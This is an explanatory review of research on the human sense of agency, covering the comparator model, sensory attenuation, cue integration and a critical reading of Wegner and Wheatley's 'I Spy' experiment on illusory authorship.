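# Illusions of authorship in the psychology of the sense of agency

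## What is the sense of agency, and when is it mistaken?

The sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. It is usually accurate, and so ordinary that people seldom notice it. Psychologists therefore study it mostly by setting up situations in which it could be wrong. Wegner and Wheatley (1999) devised one such situation in *Apparent Mental Causation*. Two people sit across a small table from each other, with their fingertips on opposite edges of a board that rests on a computer mouse. Together they steer a cursor in slow circles over a picture crowded with toys. About every half-minute the cursor stops, and each person marks on a line how much they intended that stop.

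It is obvious who is moving the mouse when one person is using it, but hard to tell when two people are, because the board feels much the same under the fingertips whether a person is pushing it or following it. A person can also be quite sure who is moving it and be wrong.

The term "sense of agency" is fairly recent, but the topic is older. The encyclopaedia entry *Sense of Agency* (Haggard, 2026) credits the French philosopher Maine de Biran with the first discussion of a specific experience of agency. Much of the modern interest came from patients. After certain injuries to the frontal lobes, a person's hand may reach for nearby objects without the person feeling that they are doing it. Some people with psychosis experience their own thoughts and movements as the work of an outside force, and a few believe they control events on which they have no influence. The errors psychologists study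 in healthy people are milder, and researchers usually have to work to produce them.

### Agency, ownership, control and authorship

Several things sound like the sense of agency but are distinct from it. One is body ownership, the experience that a limb or a body is one's own, whether or not it moves. In *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000), the philosopher Shaun Gallagher drew the contrast between the two that most researchers now use. He observes that when someone reaches for a cup, the two experiences coincide and can't be told apart. But if someone shoves you from behind, you experience the moving body as yours without experiencing yourself as the cause of the movement. The same is true when a doctor lifts a patient's arm.

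De Haan and de Bruin (2009), in *Reconstructing the minimal self*, re-examined Gallagher's examples and argued that the split is less clean, because the two experiences affect each other and blend together. They may well be right about the experiences, but the shove still shows that "is this my body?" and "did I do this?" are different questions with different answers, which is enough reason to use separate terms.

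Actual control is the degree to which the outcome would have differed if the person had intended or done something else. It is not an experience, so an electrician can sometimes judge it better than the person can. According to Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, many "close door" buttons in lifts do nothing, and neither do many buttons at pedestrian crossings, where a timer runs the lights. The lift doors close anyway, and hardly anyone notices that pressing the button made no difference. Moore's other example comes from the sociologist Henslin, who spent some weeks in the 1960s with cab drivers in St. Louis and joined their dice games. The drivers threw hard when they needed a high number and gently when they needed a low one.

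It is just as familiar to control an action without much sense of controlling it. Wegner and Wheatley describe someone who gets into the car on a day off and absently drives all the way to work. The driver makes every turn, and a different turn would lead somewhere else, but the driver has little feeling of having willed the trip.

Psychologists often use "authorship" as a synonym for agency, which is harmless when discussing a hand movement but causes problems when discussing a text. Here, authorship means being the source of a thing, the one whose thoughts or intentions it expresses. A court stenographer has almost complete control over what appears in the transcript, since pressing other keys would have produced other words, but she did not author any of the testimony.

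Psychological ownership is the feeling that a text, an idea or a product is "mine", as distinct from having controlled how it came about. The term comes from research on organisations, and Pierce, Kostova and Dirks applied it to objects "material and immaterial in nature" in *The State of Psychological Ownership*. A regular at a café may resent a stranger sitting in "his" chair, although he did not build it. Conversely, a ghostwriter may have composed every sentence of a memoir and still think of it as the client's book. The driver of a hire car likewise has a sense of agency without psychological ownership, because he feels fully in charge of the car but never feels that it is his. Psychological ownership also differs from the feeling of owning one's body, since people call both a favourite mug and a left foot "mine" but feel only the foot to be part of their body.

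A person can have a sense of agency for their own movement or for what the movement brings about. Christensen and Grunbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, complain that the field persistently confuses the two. *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, a 2019 review of research on intentional action, illustrates the difference with Peter, a member of a firing squad in which one rifle conventionally holds a blank. Peter may doubt that his shot killed the prisoner, but he is unlikely to doubt that he pulled the trigger.

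Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, adds a level before the movement, the experience of forming and committing to a decision. This experience can occur without any movement. Someone who writes an angry message and then decides not to send it need not move to do so, but may have a strong sense of having decided. Kong objects that researchers have rarely tried to measure this level by itself. Most experiments have used key presses that produce tones or flashes, and Haggard points out that in most of them the experimenter has more or less told the participant which action to make.

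### Feeling and judgement

The sense of agency has two layers. The *feeling of agency* is the background experience of acting, which Moore compares to a buzz that accompanies voluntary movement while one is thinking about something else. The *judgement of agency* is the explicit belief or report that one performed the action. In *The experience of agency*, Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013) describe the feeling as automatic and needing no concepts, and the judgement as "the formation of a belief about who the initiator of the movement was". On their account, the judgement starts from the feeling but also draws on whatever else the person knows or assumes, including the setting, general beliefs about how things work, and social norms.

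The feeling of agency and the judgment of agency can differ. Suppose you are alone in a room, you press a switch, and something happens that you did not expect. The surprise weakens your feeling that you caused it, but nobody else is there, so you conclude that it must have been you. Similarly, the driver who ends up at the office felt little agency, but if a colleague asked who drove her there, she would correctly say that she did.

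A person who answers a question about agency is giving a judgement. They may be reporting a feeling they already had, or they may have inferred the answer on the spot from the circumstances. The answer can be worded identically either way, which matters when interpreting experiments.

### Two ways to be wrong

A person can be mistaken about agency in two ways. In a *false claim*, which Haggard calls a false positive error, they believe they caused something that someone or something else caused. In *false disowning*, which he calls a false negative error, they believe someone or something else caused something that they caused themselves.

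| What actually caused the event | The person credits himself or herself | The person credits someone or something else |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Correct claim | False disowning |
| Someone or something else | False claim | Correct denial |

Someone who believes that a dead button closed the lift doors has made a false claim. Someone who rests an elbow on the keyboard, sees the letter *j* repeat across the screen and blames the computer has falsely disowned a line of text. The absent-minded driver makes neither error, because a weak feeling of agency is not false disowning if the person still gives the right answer about who did it.

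The table simplifies by assuming that each event has one cause. In the shared-board task, both people may have contributed to a stop, in which case "partly me" is the correct answer and "me" is an exaggeration. Haggard notes that few studies have looked at cases like this. In the standard set-up, the participant's key press is the only cause of the tone that follows.

Judgements of agency have consequences outside the laboratory, including in court. Haggard describes a finding of guilt as in effect a third party's judgement of agency, which can contradict the defendant's own report of his experience. In *Sense of agency in joint action*, Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues (2024) link the sense of agency to responsibility when people act together, and they regard the experience of agency alongside artificial partners as a pressing case of this link.

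The distinctions above matter in practice once a machine supplies part of an action or a text. Someone who types half a sentence and accepts the other half from an AI system has control in one sense, because he could have refused the suggestion. He may not be the author of the thought it contains, but he may still feel that the paragraph is his. Kong is concerned with an earlier point, where a system influences which decision a person makes and leaves him to carry it out. A writer who wrongly believes that she directed an argument has little reason to check where it came from. If she wrongly disowns her part, she may blame the software for an instruction she gave it.

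### What people report, and how

Researchers use two kinds of evidence about the sense of agency. *Explicit measures* are participants' ratings of their control or authorship. *Implicit measures* are indirect signs that experimenters take to accompany agency, such as a shift in when people perceive an action and its effect, or a tone seeming quieter to people when their own key press produced it.

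Researchers can simply ask people whether they caused an action, since the sense of agency is an experience and the person having it seems best placed to report it. But Haggard points out that "Did you do that?" is a bizarre question to ask someone who has just pressed a key in an empty room, so experimenters have to introduce some real or apparent doubt about who acted before the answers become informative. Moore adds that explicit reports are open to demand effects, in which participants guess what the experimenter hopes to find and answer accordingly. Implicit measures largely avoid this because nobody mentions agency to the participant, but they require more inference to get from the measurement to the experience. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (2026) treats implicit measures as proxies that do not directly address the subjective side of agency,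 and researchers still dispute whether these measures and explicit ratings concern the same experience.

The wording of an explicit question matters too. In some studies, participants rate their agreement with a statement such as "I caused X" from 1 to 99. In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, Dewey and Knoblich (2014) instead asked people to rate, on a nine-point scale, how confident they felt that their key presses had produced the tones. Other researchers ask about control, responsibility or predictability. In *Explicit Sense of Agency Ratings Capture Distinct Constructs*, Gutzeit, Forster and colleagues object that the field often treats these as interchangeable. They can differ, since people can predict the sunrise without feeling in control of it, and a driver may feel responsible for skidding on ice even if she could do nothing to stop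 it.

Almost all of these are graded ratings. Haggard says that agency "comes by degrees", so a graded scale is a reasonable choice, but summarising the results can cause problems. In the shared-board task, participants marked a 14-centimetre line that ran from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the experimenters converted each mark to a number from 0 to 100.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average mark on such a line is 20 in one condition and 35 in another. The average has moved about two centimetres and is still in the lower half of the line. This does not show that people in the second condition claimed an action that was not theirs, because the average does not reveal whose marks differed. Everyone may have marked the line slightly higher, without anyone making an outright claim. Or 15 people in every 100 may have moved from one end to the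 other, making an outright claim, while the rest stayed where they were.

The labels on the line are a further complication, because no point on it means "my partner stopped it". Someone who is certain that the other person stopped the cursor can only report having allowed the stop, which means something different. Marks in the middle are also ambiguous, because they could stand for a half-intention, a fair guess that both people contributed, or having no idea.

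To interpret a rating of authorship, a reader needs to know how people rate actions they really performed. A rating of 50 for someone else's action is a partial, confused claim of authorship if people rate their own free actions at 95 on the same scale, but it is much more striking if they rate their own at only 55. When a paper says that participants "claimed" or "felt they had caused" an event, it is safest to assume only that their ratings rose somewhat, unless the experimenters also asked them a yes-or-no question.

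## How does the brain recognise its own movements?

Someone moving a mouse alone does not have to work out who is moving it. The best-known explanation for this, the comparator model, grew out of research on how the brain controls movement. When you turn your eyes to the left, the image of the room slides across your retinas, but the room seems to stay still. Sperry (1950) and von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950) proposed that the brain keeps a copy of its command to the eye muscles and uses it to discount this motion. Jeannerod (2008), in *The sense of agency and its disturbances in schizophrenia*, points out that the same mechanism could separate the effects of a person's own actions from everything else that happens.

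### From command to prediction error

Suppose you want to move a cursor to an icon straight ahead of it. That is the goal, and the brain turns it into a motor command, the signals that make the arm muscles contract. It also makes a duplicate of the command, the efference copy, and feeds this into a forward model, which is a simulation in the nervous system of what a command will lead to. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, distinguish a part that works out how the arm will move from a part that works out what the movement will look and feel like. The output is the predicted feedback. Then the arm moves, and the eyes, skin, muscles and joints supply the actual feedback. What remains is a subtraction:

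prediction error = actual feedback − predicted feedback

If the error is close to zero, the brain treats the movement as its own and the person has a sense of agency for it. If the error is large, the brain treats what it sensed as an outside event, and the sense of agency weakens or disappears. Jeannerod considers the cerebellum a good candidate for the subtraction, because it receives copies of motor commands as well as signals from the moving body.

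Suppose your hand moves 10 centimetres straight ahead at 20 centimetres a second. The forward model predicts that the cursor will end up 10 centimetres ahead and 0 to the side. If a computer secretly rotates the cursor's path 10 degrees to the right, the cursor ends up 1.7 centimetres to the right of the predicted position and 0.2 short of it. If the computer instead delays the cursor by 150 milliseconds, the cursor is only 7 centimetres ahead when your hand reaches 10, so it is 3 centimetres short. The rotation error grows the further your hand moves, while the delay error disappears once your hand stops and the cursor catches up.

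### Why people cannot tickle themselves

The brain can weaken sensations that it predicts. A touch feels weaker when people give it to themselves than when it comes from outside, an effect psychologists call sensory attenuation. Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025), in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, describe the usual test, which Shergill and colleagues devised. A motor presses a lever onto the participant's left index finger, and the participant then tries to reproduce the force. Participants either press the lever with their right index finger, almost as if one finger were pushing on the other, or move a slider or joystick that controls the motor's force. They come fairly close with the slider but consistently press too hard with the finger, apparently because their own press feels weaker than it is.

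Researchers had disagreed about whether the brain reduces the felt strength of a self-made touch by a fixed amount or in proportion to its strength. To take invented numbers, a fixed reduction might lead someone matching a target force to press 1 newton too hard, whether the target was 1 newton or 4. Under proportional scaling, she might press half as hard again, giving 1.5 newtons for the small target and 6 for the large one. Valè and colleagues fitted both versions to four sets of data, one of them from 121 people, and proportional scaling fitted decisively better. This supports the idea of a forward model, because the brain must predict how strong a touch will be to scale it, whereas it could subtract a fixed amount knowing only that a touch was coming.

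The prediction makes a touch feel weaker even when it turns out to be wrong. According to *Predictions of bimanual self-touch determine the temporal tuning of somatosensory perception*, when people expect their hands to meet but the hands unexpectedly miss, a touch from a device at that moment still feels weaker. The touch does not feel weaker if they deliberately stop the moving hand before it reaches the other.

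Tickling is the everyday example, but the word covers two sensations, as Kilteni (2025) warns in *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior*. Anyone can produce the light, itchy kind on their own forearm with a feather, but people can hardly ever give themselves the kind that comes from firm touches to the ribs or the soles of the feet and makes them squirm and laugh. Windt, Harkness and Lenggenhager (2014), in *Tickle me, I think I might be dreaming!*, describe an experiment in which Weiskrantz and colleagues used a purpose-built machine to compare sources of a tickle. The tickle was weakest when people moved the machine themselves, strongest when someone else moved it, and in between when the person's hand moved passively with the machine, without a motor command. So both the motor command and the feeling of one's own hand moving weaken the tickle.

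Blakemore and colleagues later added a delay between the movement of a person's right hand and the robot arm's touch on the left palm. *Seeking a unified framework for cerebellar function and dysfunction* reports that activity in the right side of the cerebellum rose with the length of the delay, as one would expect if the cerebellum registers the prediction error.

But Kilteni still lists our inability to tickle ourselves among the unsolved questions, and there is a rival explanation. *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* reports that when people made tickling movements on themselves while somebody else tickled them, the other person's tickling became less ticklish too. An efference copy could not have predicted the other person's movements, so the paper proposes that touching oneself dampens touch more generally. That may well be right for tickling, but it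 fits the force-matching results less well, because general damping would not explain why the reduction tracks the predicted force so closely.

Attenuation is distinct from the sense of agency, whatever causes it. The participant with the slider controls how hard the motor presses and knows it, yet the touch feels about as strong as a touch produced by someone or something else. A weakened touch is therefore good evidence that the motor system predicted it, but much poorer evidence that the person felt in control.

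### Experiments with false feedback

If the sense of agency depends on a comparison, changing the feedback should change the sense of agency. T. I. Nielsen tried this in 1963. His participants drew a line while watching what looked like their own hand but was an experimenter's. When the hand they saw strayed to one side, they moved their own hand the other way to correct it. Jeannerod reports that they felt they had lost control of their movements, "as if driving on ice".

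This result only partly fits the comparator model. The mismatch reduced people's feeling of control, as the model predicts, but they believed they were seeing their own hand failing to move as they intended, rather than somebody else's hand.

In *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) used a computer to create a precise mismatch between the movements people made and what they saw. Thirteen people drew lines straight ahead on a graphics tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed them the line from a computer screen, which on some trials veered left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. Participants steered the other way to keep the visible line straight, so the line they drew was crooked. When asked which way their hand had gone, they grossly underestimated how far it had strayed, and nine of the thirteen got even the direction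 wrong. Participants did no better in a second session, in which they answered by drawing the movement again with their eyes closed.

Participants' brains had evidently detected the error, since their hands corrected for it, but they were aware of little of this. Fourneret and Jeannerod conclude that people "are not aware of signals generated by their own movements", which is a broad conclusion to draw from thirteen people and deviations of at most 10 degrees. People do notice larger deviations. In *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories*, participants walked towards targets in virtual reality while the display sometimes bent their path. They accepted 95.7% of the undistorted trials as their own movement but only 6% of those bent by 30 degrees, and the average threshold was 14.7 degrees. When they did a second mental task while walking,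 they wrongly accepted more of the trials bent by 10 or 15 degrees.

A walker who rejects a bent path has noticed that something is off without concluding that somebody else was walking. Jeannerod separates knowing *how* one is moving from knowing *who* is moving, and gives the example of two surgeons who watch several gloved hands through one magnifying lens. Each surgeon steers the right pair without thinking about it, but might not be able to say whose hand is whose if asked. Penton, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits*, cite a similar split in work by Farrer and colleagues, whose participants readily noticed when the image of their movement lagged but seldom attributed the lagging movement to another person.

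In *Looking for the agent*, Daprati, Franck and colleagues (1997) asked 30 healthy people and 30 patients with schizophrenia to judge whether a hand on a screen was their own. Participants made simple finger and wrist movements with a hand they could not see, while the screen showed a live image of either that hand or an experimenter's hand making the same movement or a different one. According to Jeannerod, the healthy participants claimed the experimenter's hand as their own about 30% of the time when it made the same movement.

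That figure looks rather low under the comparator model, although it often serves as evidence of how easily people can be fooled. The seen movement matched the intended one, so the error should have been small and people should have claimed the hand nearly every time. Presumably they detected small differences in timing between the experimenter's copy and their own movement. The experiment also may not have measured agency, because "Is this your hand?" is about whose body one sees, and people might answer it from the look of the hand.

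Van den Bos and Jeannerod followed this up in 2002 by showing both hands at once and then pointing to the place where one of them had been. Participants could now mistakenly claim the experimenter's hand or disown their own, and they made the first mistake more often. They did so even when the experimenters had removed every cue that could distinguish the hands and the answers were no better than chance. A comparison that yields no information can't favour either answer, so the bias towards "mine" must have come from something else.

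Sirigu and colleagues (1999), in *Perception of self-generated movement following left parietal lesion*, tested the idea in people with apraxia, a difficulty in making skilled, deliberate movements that does not come from weakness or loss of sensation. They gave a task like Daprati's to three people with apraxia after damage to the left parietal cortex, six healthy people, and two neurological patients without apraxia. The patients with apraxia recognised their own hand, and they rejected the experimenter's hand when it made a different movement. They did worse than the healthy group only when the experimenter made the same movement as they did and the gesture was a complicated one that used several fingers.

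Patients sometimes fumbled the gesture, watched the experimenter's hand perform it properly, and claimed that hand as their own. An intact comparator should have detected the mismatch between what they saw and what their fingers were doing. The patients seem to have compared the hand on the screen with the gesture they meant to make. Pazzaglia and Galli (2014), in *Loss of agency in apraxia*, suggest that such patients may fail to compare the expected feedback from a movement with the actual feedback. The study had three patients and did not directly measure their predictions, so it supports this explanation without ruling out others, such as trouble sensing the position of one's fingers in a complicated gesture.

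### What a comparison cannot explain

The model applies only when a person moves or at least tries to move, but people sometimes feel they have acted without doing either. Moore and Fletcher describe how Desmurget and colleagues electrically stimulated the brains of seven patients during surgery. Stimulating the inferior parietal cortex made patients feel that they intended to move. When the current was stronger, they reported that they had moved, although no movement was detectable. Stimulating the premotor cortex, which is further forward, made patients move without any experience of moving.

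According to Moore and Fletcher, the comparator model can't account for the parietal reports, because without a movement there was nothing to compare. A defender of the model could answer that a motionless arm still sends signals, and that the current may have triggered a prediction that the patients experienced instead of those signals. But then the prediction error would have been large, which, under the model, should remove the sense of agency.

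It is even harder to explain why people usually feel that they are the ones doing their thinking, because a thought involves no limb movement and produces no sensory feedback. It is also unclear what predicting a thought would involve, since predicting exactly what one is about to think would already mean thinking it. Swiney and Sousa argued in 2014 that motor prediction could plausibly contribute to the sense of agency for inner speech. Perhaps it does, since inner speech is much like talking aloud, but this would not obviously explain the sense of agency for a mental image or a sudden idea.

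Comparing predicted and actual sensations also can't identify the source of a result whenever one movement can have many different results. For example, pressing the key that accepts a suggested sentence feels as predicted whatever the sentence contains, so the match doesn't show who came up with the words.

Beliefs pose a different problem because they can alter the sense of agency while the movement and the feedback stay the same. In an experiment that Moore and Fletcher review, either a participant or a confederate of the experimenter could cause an outcome. The researchers measured agency implicitly, by how much the interval between action and outcome seemed to shrink. It seemed to shrink more when participants believed that they had caused the outcome than when they believed the confederate had. Prompting someone to think a relevant thought just before a movement can also raise their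 ratings of authorship, and this is the starting point of Wegner's rival theory of apparent mental causation.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen responded in 2008 with a two-step account that introduced the distinction between the feeling and the judgement of agency. They kept the comparator but limited it to helping produce the feeling, through a match or mismatch between predicted and actual feedback. The judgement comes in a second step and can also draw on beliefs.

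This two-step account fits Nielsen's participants well. The first step gave them a strange feeling, and the second gave them the reasonable belief that the hand in front of them must be theirs. The account also explains how beliefs can change what people report. However, when feelings and beliefs conflict, it does not predict which will have more influence, or how much more.

Moore and Fletcher offer a rule for that. Their theory, cue integration, borrows from research on perception, where the same problem comes up whenever two senses disagree. A person judging the size of an object by sight and touch gets two slightly different estimates, each with some random variation. The best way to combine them is a weighted average in which the less variable estimate counts for more:

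weight of a cue = (1 ÷ its variance) ÷ (the sum of 1 ÷ variance over all the cues)

People judging size do behave this way. They rely mostly on sight, and when experimenters blur what they see, they shift towards touch.

Here is an invented example, with agency on a scale from 0 ("not mine") to 1 ("mine"). The evidence from the movement gives 0.1, with a variance of 0.01. The person had been thinking of the action just beforehand, and this thought gives 0.9, with a variance of 0.09. Each cue's weight is proportional to one divided by its variance, which is 100 for the movement and about 11 for the thought, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the person correctly feels that the action was not theirs. Now suppose the movement evidence becomes less reliable and its variance rises to 0.09 as well. Each cue then gets half the weight, and the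 estimate is 0.5. The person is now undecided, although the thought is unchanged and the movement evidence still points to "not mine".

The shared board in Wegner and Wheatley's experiment is plausibly a real case of weak movement evidence, since pushing the board and following it feel so alike. Moore and Fletcher also cite a more direct result, in which giving people thoughts about an outcome in advance affected their implicit sense of agency whether or not they controlled the movement themselves, but significantly more when they did not.

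In its full form the theory adds expectations that the person had all along. Moore and Fletcher treat the sense of agency as the answer to a question in probability: given the evidence, how likely is it that I did this? By Bayes' rule,

P(mine | evidence) = P(evidence | mine) × P(mine) ÷ P(evidence)

P(mine) is the probability the person would have given before having any evidence. When there are several cues, P(evidence | mine) is the product of their separate probabilities, which assumes that the cues are independent of one another once it is settled who acted. Moore and Fletcher concede that this will not always hold. The formula can explain the bias that van den Bos and Jeannerod found. If the evidence is equally likely whoever acted, the probability that the movement is one's own stays at P(mine). That prior is high because a moving hand that appears where one's own hand should be has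 nearly always been one's own.

Cue integration can be made to fit almost any result. In the size experiments, researchers can measure how variable a person's judgements are by sight alone and by touch alone, then predict what will happen when both are available. Nobody has an equally good way to measure the variance of a "prior thought", so if a belief overrides the movement evidence, researchers can always say afterwards that the belief was more reliable. Moore and Fletcher admit that their evidence is indirect, and they propose varying the reliability of two agency cues independently to see whether the weights change accordingly.

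### Later tests, with and without brain stimulation

Penton and colleagues examined how much the prediction itself matters. Their participants used a trackpad to steer a cursor along a drawing of a snake and then rated how much control they had. In one version, for between 10% and 40% of the trial, the cursor froze while they were moving or jittered while they were still. Ratings depended on how much of the time the cursor followed the participant's movements and on how far its path deviated from theirs. When the researchers held the size of the deviation constant and changed only how predictable it was, the ratings did not reliably change. This is hard for the comparator model to explain, because a forward model should learn a steady deviation and stop treating it as an error. Participants should therefore have felt more in control with a steady deviation than with an erratic one, unless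 the sessions were too short for the learning.

Brain stimulation should in principle be more informative than brain scans, because it can show whether a region contributes to an experience or is merely active at the same time. The clearest result concerns attenuation. *Platform Technology for Extended Reality Biofeedback Training Under Operant Conditioning* summarises an experiment in which Voss and colleagues used magnetic pulses to make the motor cortex less excitable. Participants then attenuated their own touch less and matched forces more accurately.

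Stimulation studies of agency itself have had less consistent results. Many researchers think the region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet detects mismatches between expected and actual feedback, and Khalighinejad and Haggard found in 2015 that a weak current over this region on the left side of the brain reduced the implicit sense of agency. *Neurostimulation and Sense of Agency* reports two experiments with such currents that produced no significant effects, followed by an attempt to replicate the 2015 finding.

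Pryke, Jayachandran and Martin (2025), in *The causal neural substrates underpinning prospective and retrospective sense of agency*, ran a larger, preregistered test with 104 people, who each had one session of real stimulation and one of sham. Participants pressed either a key they chose freely or one they were told to press, then heard a cash-machine sound for winning points or a klaxon for losing them. Their choice of key did not affect which sound they heard. The researchers measured agency by how much shorter the time between the key press and the sound seemed. They expected stimulation of the temporoparietal region to weaken this effect, most of all after a loss. They expected stimulation of the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is active when people choose freely, to strengthen it for free choices.

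Stimulating either region widened the gap between wins and losses, but only in the group that judged the time of the sound, not in the group that judged the time of the key press. If one region detected mismatches and the other handled choice, stimulating them should have had different effects on how people responded to winning and losing. Pryke and colleagues suggest that the current may have acted on attention. Their experiment also does not settle whether cue integration is right, because they varied choice and reward but not the reliability of the cues.

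## What did the "I Spy" experiment show?

Moore and Fletcher treat the thought before a movement as one of several cues, but Wegner considered it the main one. According to his theory of apparent mental causation, people feel that they willed an act when they infer that their own thought caused it. They infer this much as they infer that one billiard ball set another rolling, and they can be wrong for the same reasons.

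### When a thought looks like a cause

Wegner and Wheatley explain the theory with a tree. You are in a park on a windless day, looking at one limb, and you get the idea that it is about to move, and it does. A little later you look back, think it will move again, and it does. By now you would probably feel that you were somehow moving it. Wegner and Wheatley argue that people are in the same position with their own limbs. A person gets an idea of what an arm will do, finds the arm doing it, and concludes that the idea caused the movement.

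Wegner and Wheatley use the example of the tree limb to derive three conditions for feeling that your thought caused an act. The thought has to come just before the act (priority). If the limb moved first, your thought would merely be a perception of something that had already happened. The thought also has to match the act (consistency). If you thought of the limb and a nearby chicken dropped to its knees instead, you would not connect the two. Finally, there must be no visible rival cause (exclusivity). You would not feel responsible if you saw a lumberjack moving the limb.

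The psychologist Albert Michotte had found similar conditions for physical events. When one object moves up to another and the second immediately moves off in the same direction, people see the first launch the second. If the second object pauses before moving, it seems to have started by itself.

It is less clear how long before an act a thought can come and still seem to cause it. Wegner and Wheatley offer two estimates. The first is that a thought might stay in mind for about three seconds, which is how often an ambiguous drawing such as the Necker cube, a wire-frame box that can be seen from two angles, flips from one view to the other. The second is up to 30 seconds, which is how long people can hold an item in short-term memory without rehearsing it. The second estimate is ten times the first, so the theory allows a wide range of intervals.

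Wegner, in *The mind's best trick*, illustrates exclusivity with a light that has two switches. If you decide to turn on the light and flip one switch, but see somebody's hand on the other, you will be less inclined to feel that you did it. APS's *The Mind's Self-Portrait*, a report of Wegner's lecture to the Association for Psychological Science, describes an American couple entertaining guests in Paris. They opened the drapes shortly before 6 p.m., and the husband flipped a wall switch just as the lights of the Eiffel Tower came on. His thought came just before the event and matched it, and no other cause was visible. But he knew the lights came on at six, so presumably he did not fool himself. Exclusivity must therefore cover causes a person knows about as well as those they can see.

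In Wegner's theory, unlike the comparator model, a feeling of authorship does not require a motor command. The theory therefore predicts that someone who has the right thought at the right moment will feel some authorship of an event that another person caused.

### Forcing the cursor to stop

Wegner and Wheatley built the shared board to test this prediction. Each of 51 students at the University of Virginia sat opposite someone who posed as another participant but worked for the experimenters. The screen showed a picture from the book *I Spy*, which gave the experiment its name. The picture contained about 50 small objects, including a swan, a car and a plastic dinosaur.

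Both people wore headphones. They moved the cursor around for 30 seconds, and then the participant heard ten seconds of music. The experimenter had asked them to stop a few seconds into the music. On each trial the participant also heard a word, supposedly as a mild distraction. To convince participants that their partner was hearing different words, the experimenter played a few seconds of the tape and asked both people what they had heard. The confederate always named a different word.

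In fact the confederate heard only instructions. On four trials, the instructions were to steer to a particular object, such as the swan, and stop there after a countdown, about midway through the participant's music. The participant heard the word "swan" 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. The word always matched the object, and it was always unclear which person had stopped the cursor. Only the timing of the word varied, so these trials tested priority.

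Wegner and Wheatley hid these forced stops among free trials, in which the confederate let the participant choose where to stop. The first 17 participants had 23 free trials each, and the rest had 32. About half of the words on the free trials named an object in the picture, and the others named something that was not.

### Small differences and missing ratings

Participants rated the forced stops as 52% intended on average. Wegner and Wheatley show the averages for the four timings only on a graph. Shepherd (2015), in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, gives averages of 44 when the word came 30 seconds before the stop and 60 when it came 5 seconds before, a gap of about 2.2 centimetres on the line that participants marked. The philosopher Robert Reimer puts the rating at up to 65 when the word came 1 second before. The rating dropped again when the word came 1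 second after the stop.

Wegner and Wheatley tested whether the ratings rose and then fell across the four timings, and found that they did, F(1,47) = 5.00. F compares the variation that such a curve accounts for with the variation left over. If timing made no difference, a value this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100, which narrowly passes the usual threshold of 5 in 100. The result applies only to the curve as a whole. Shepherd calls the 16-point gap statistically significant, but Wegner and Wheatley report no separate test of those two timings.

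The curve is based on incomplete data. Four forced stops from each of 51 people should have produced 204 ratings, but only 27 to 40 people gave a usable rating at each timing. At least a fifth of the ratings were therefore missing. Only eight people had all four, so the curve largely compares different people rather than the same people at different timings.

The gaps arose because the confederate could not always force the stop. Sometimes the cursor was too far from the object or was just passing it. Wegner and Wheatley left out these trials, along with those on which the cursor ended up closer to another object. They used a statistical method that assumes the missing ratings are a random selection. That is doubtful, since a confederate is more likely to fail when the participant is pushing somewhere else. The remaining trials were probably those on which the participant went along with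 the confederate, and someone who has just heard "swan" may be more willing to go along with a move to the swan than someone who has not heard it yet.

The scale is an even bigger problem, because it gave participants no way to say that their partner had made the stop. Later accounts tend to obscure this. The APS report, for example, wrongly describes the rating as a choice between having willed the stop and having had the other person cause it, which would have been a better question.

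Participants also rated the free stops, which they had made themselves, as only 56% intended. Wegner and Wheatley take this as a sign that a forced stop with a well-timed word felt about as intentional as a free one. But with ratings of 56 for their own stops and 52 for somebody else's, participants were just as likely unsure about all of them. The philosopher Sven Walter objected that stops experienced as fully intended should have averaged 100. That is a little strict, because people often avoid the ends of a scale, but 56 is still far below 100.

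### Did the words steer the cursor?

If participants who heard "swan" moved towards the swan, they helped to make the forced stop, and their ratings were partly correct. Wegner and Wheatley checked for this using the free stops. When the word named an object in the picture, participants stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from that object. When the word named something not in the picture, the average distance between stops and objects was 7.83 centimetres. The difference could easily have been due to chance (p = .39).

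A difference that could be due to chance might still be real, but the published figures show roughly how large an effect the check could have missed. The 95% confidence interval runs from stops 0.3 centimetres further from the object to stops 0.8 centimetres closer. If participants usually ignored the word but occasionally went straight to the object, cutting the distance from 7.83 centimetres to zero, the data would allow for this on up to about one stop in ten. So the words had at most a weak effect on the free stops, and to that extent the check succeeds.

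But the free trials do not settle whether participants helped to make the forced stops. On a free trial, a participant who wanted to stop on the swan had to find it among some 50 objects and steer there unaided, within seconds of hearing the word. On a forced trial, the confederate was already steering there. Participants said in interviews afterwards that they had often searched the screen for the objects they heard named. A participant who had just spotted the swan and felt the board heading towards it could have helped by pushing lightly, or by ceasing to resist. Sensors under each person's fingers could have detected such help, but Wegner and Wheatley report only where the cursor stopped.

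### A joint action

Reimer (2020), in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, argues that the participants were acting jointly with the confederate and answered accordingly. Both people kept their hands on the board throughout, sometimes pushing and sometimes following. When participants were asked how much they had intended a stop, they may have taken the question to be about how much their hand had contributed rather than whether their thought had caused the movement. "Partly" would then be a reasonable answer for both forced and free stops, and the average ratings for both are close to the middle of the line.

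Reimer compares the experiment with an incident from a book by Wegner. Wegner was moving the joystick of a video game in a toy shop and believed he was making a monkey hop over barrels, but the machine was only running a demonstration. He concluded that he had thought he was doing something when he wasn't. Walter and another philosopher, Timothy O'Connor, replied that Wegner was doing something, namely moving the joystick, and was wrong only about its effects. The participants in "I Spy" were likewise moving the board. According to Reimer, any illusion they had was about how much they contributed.

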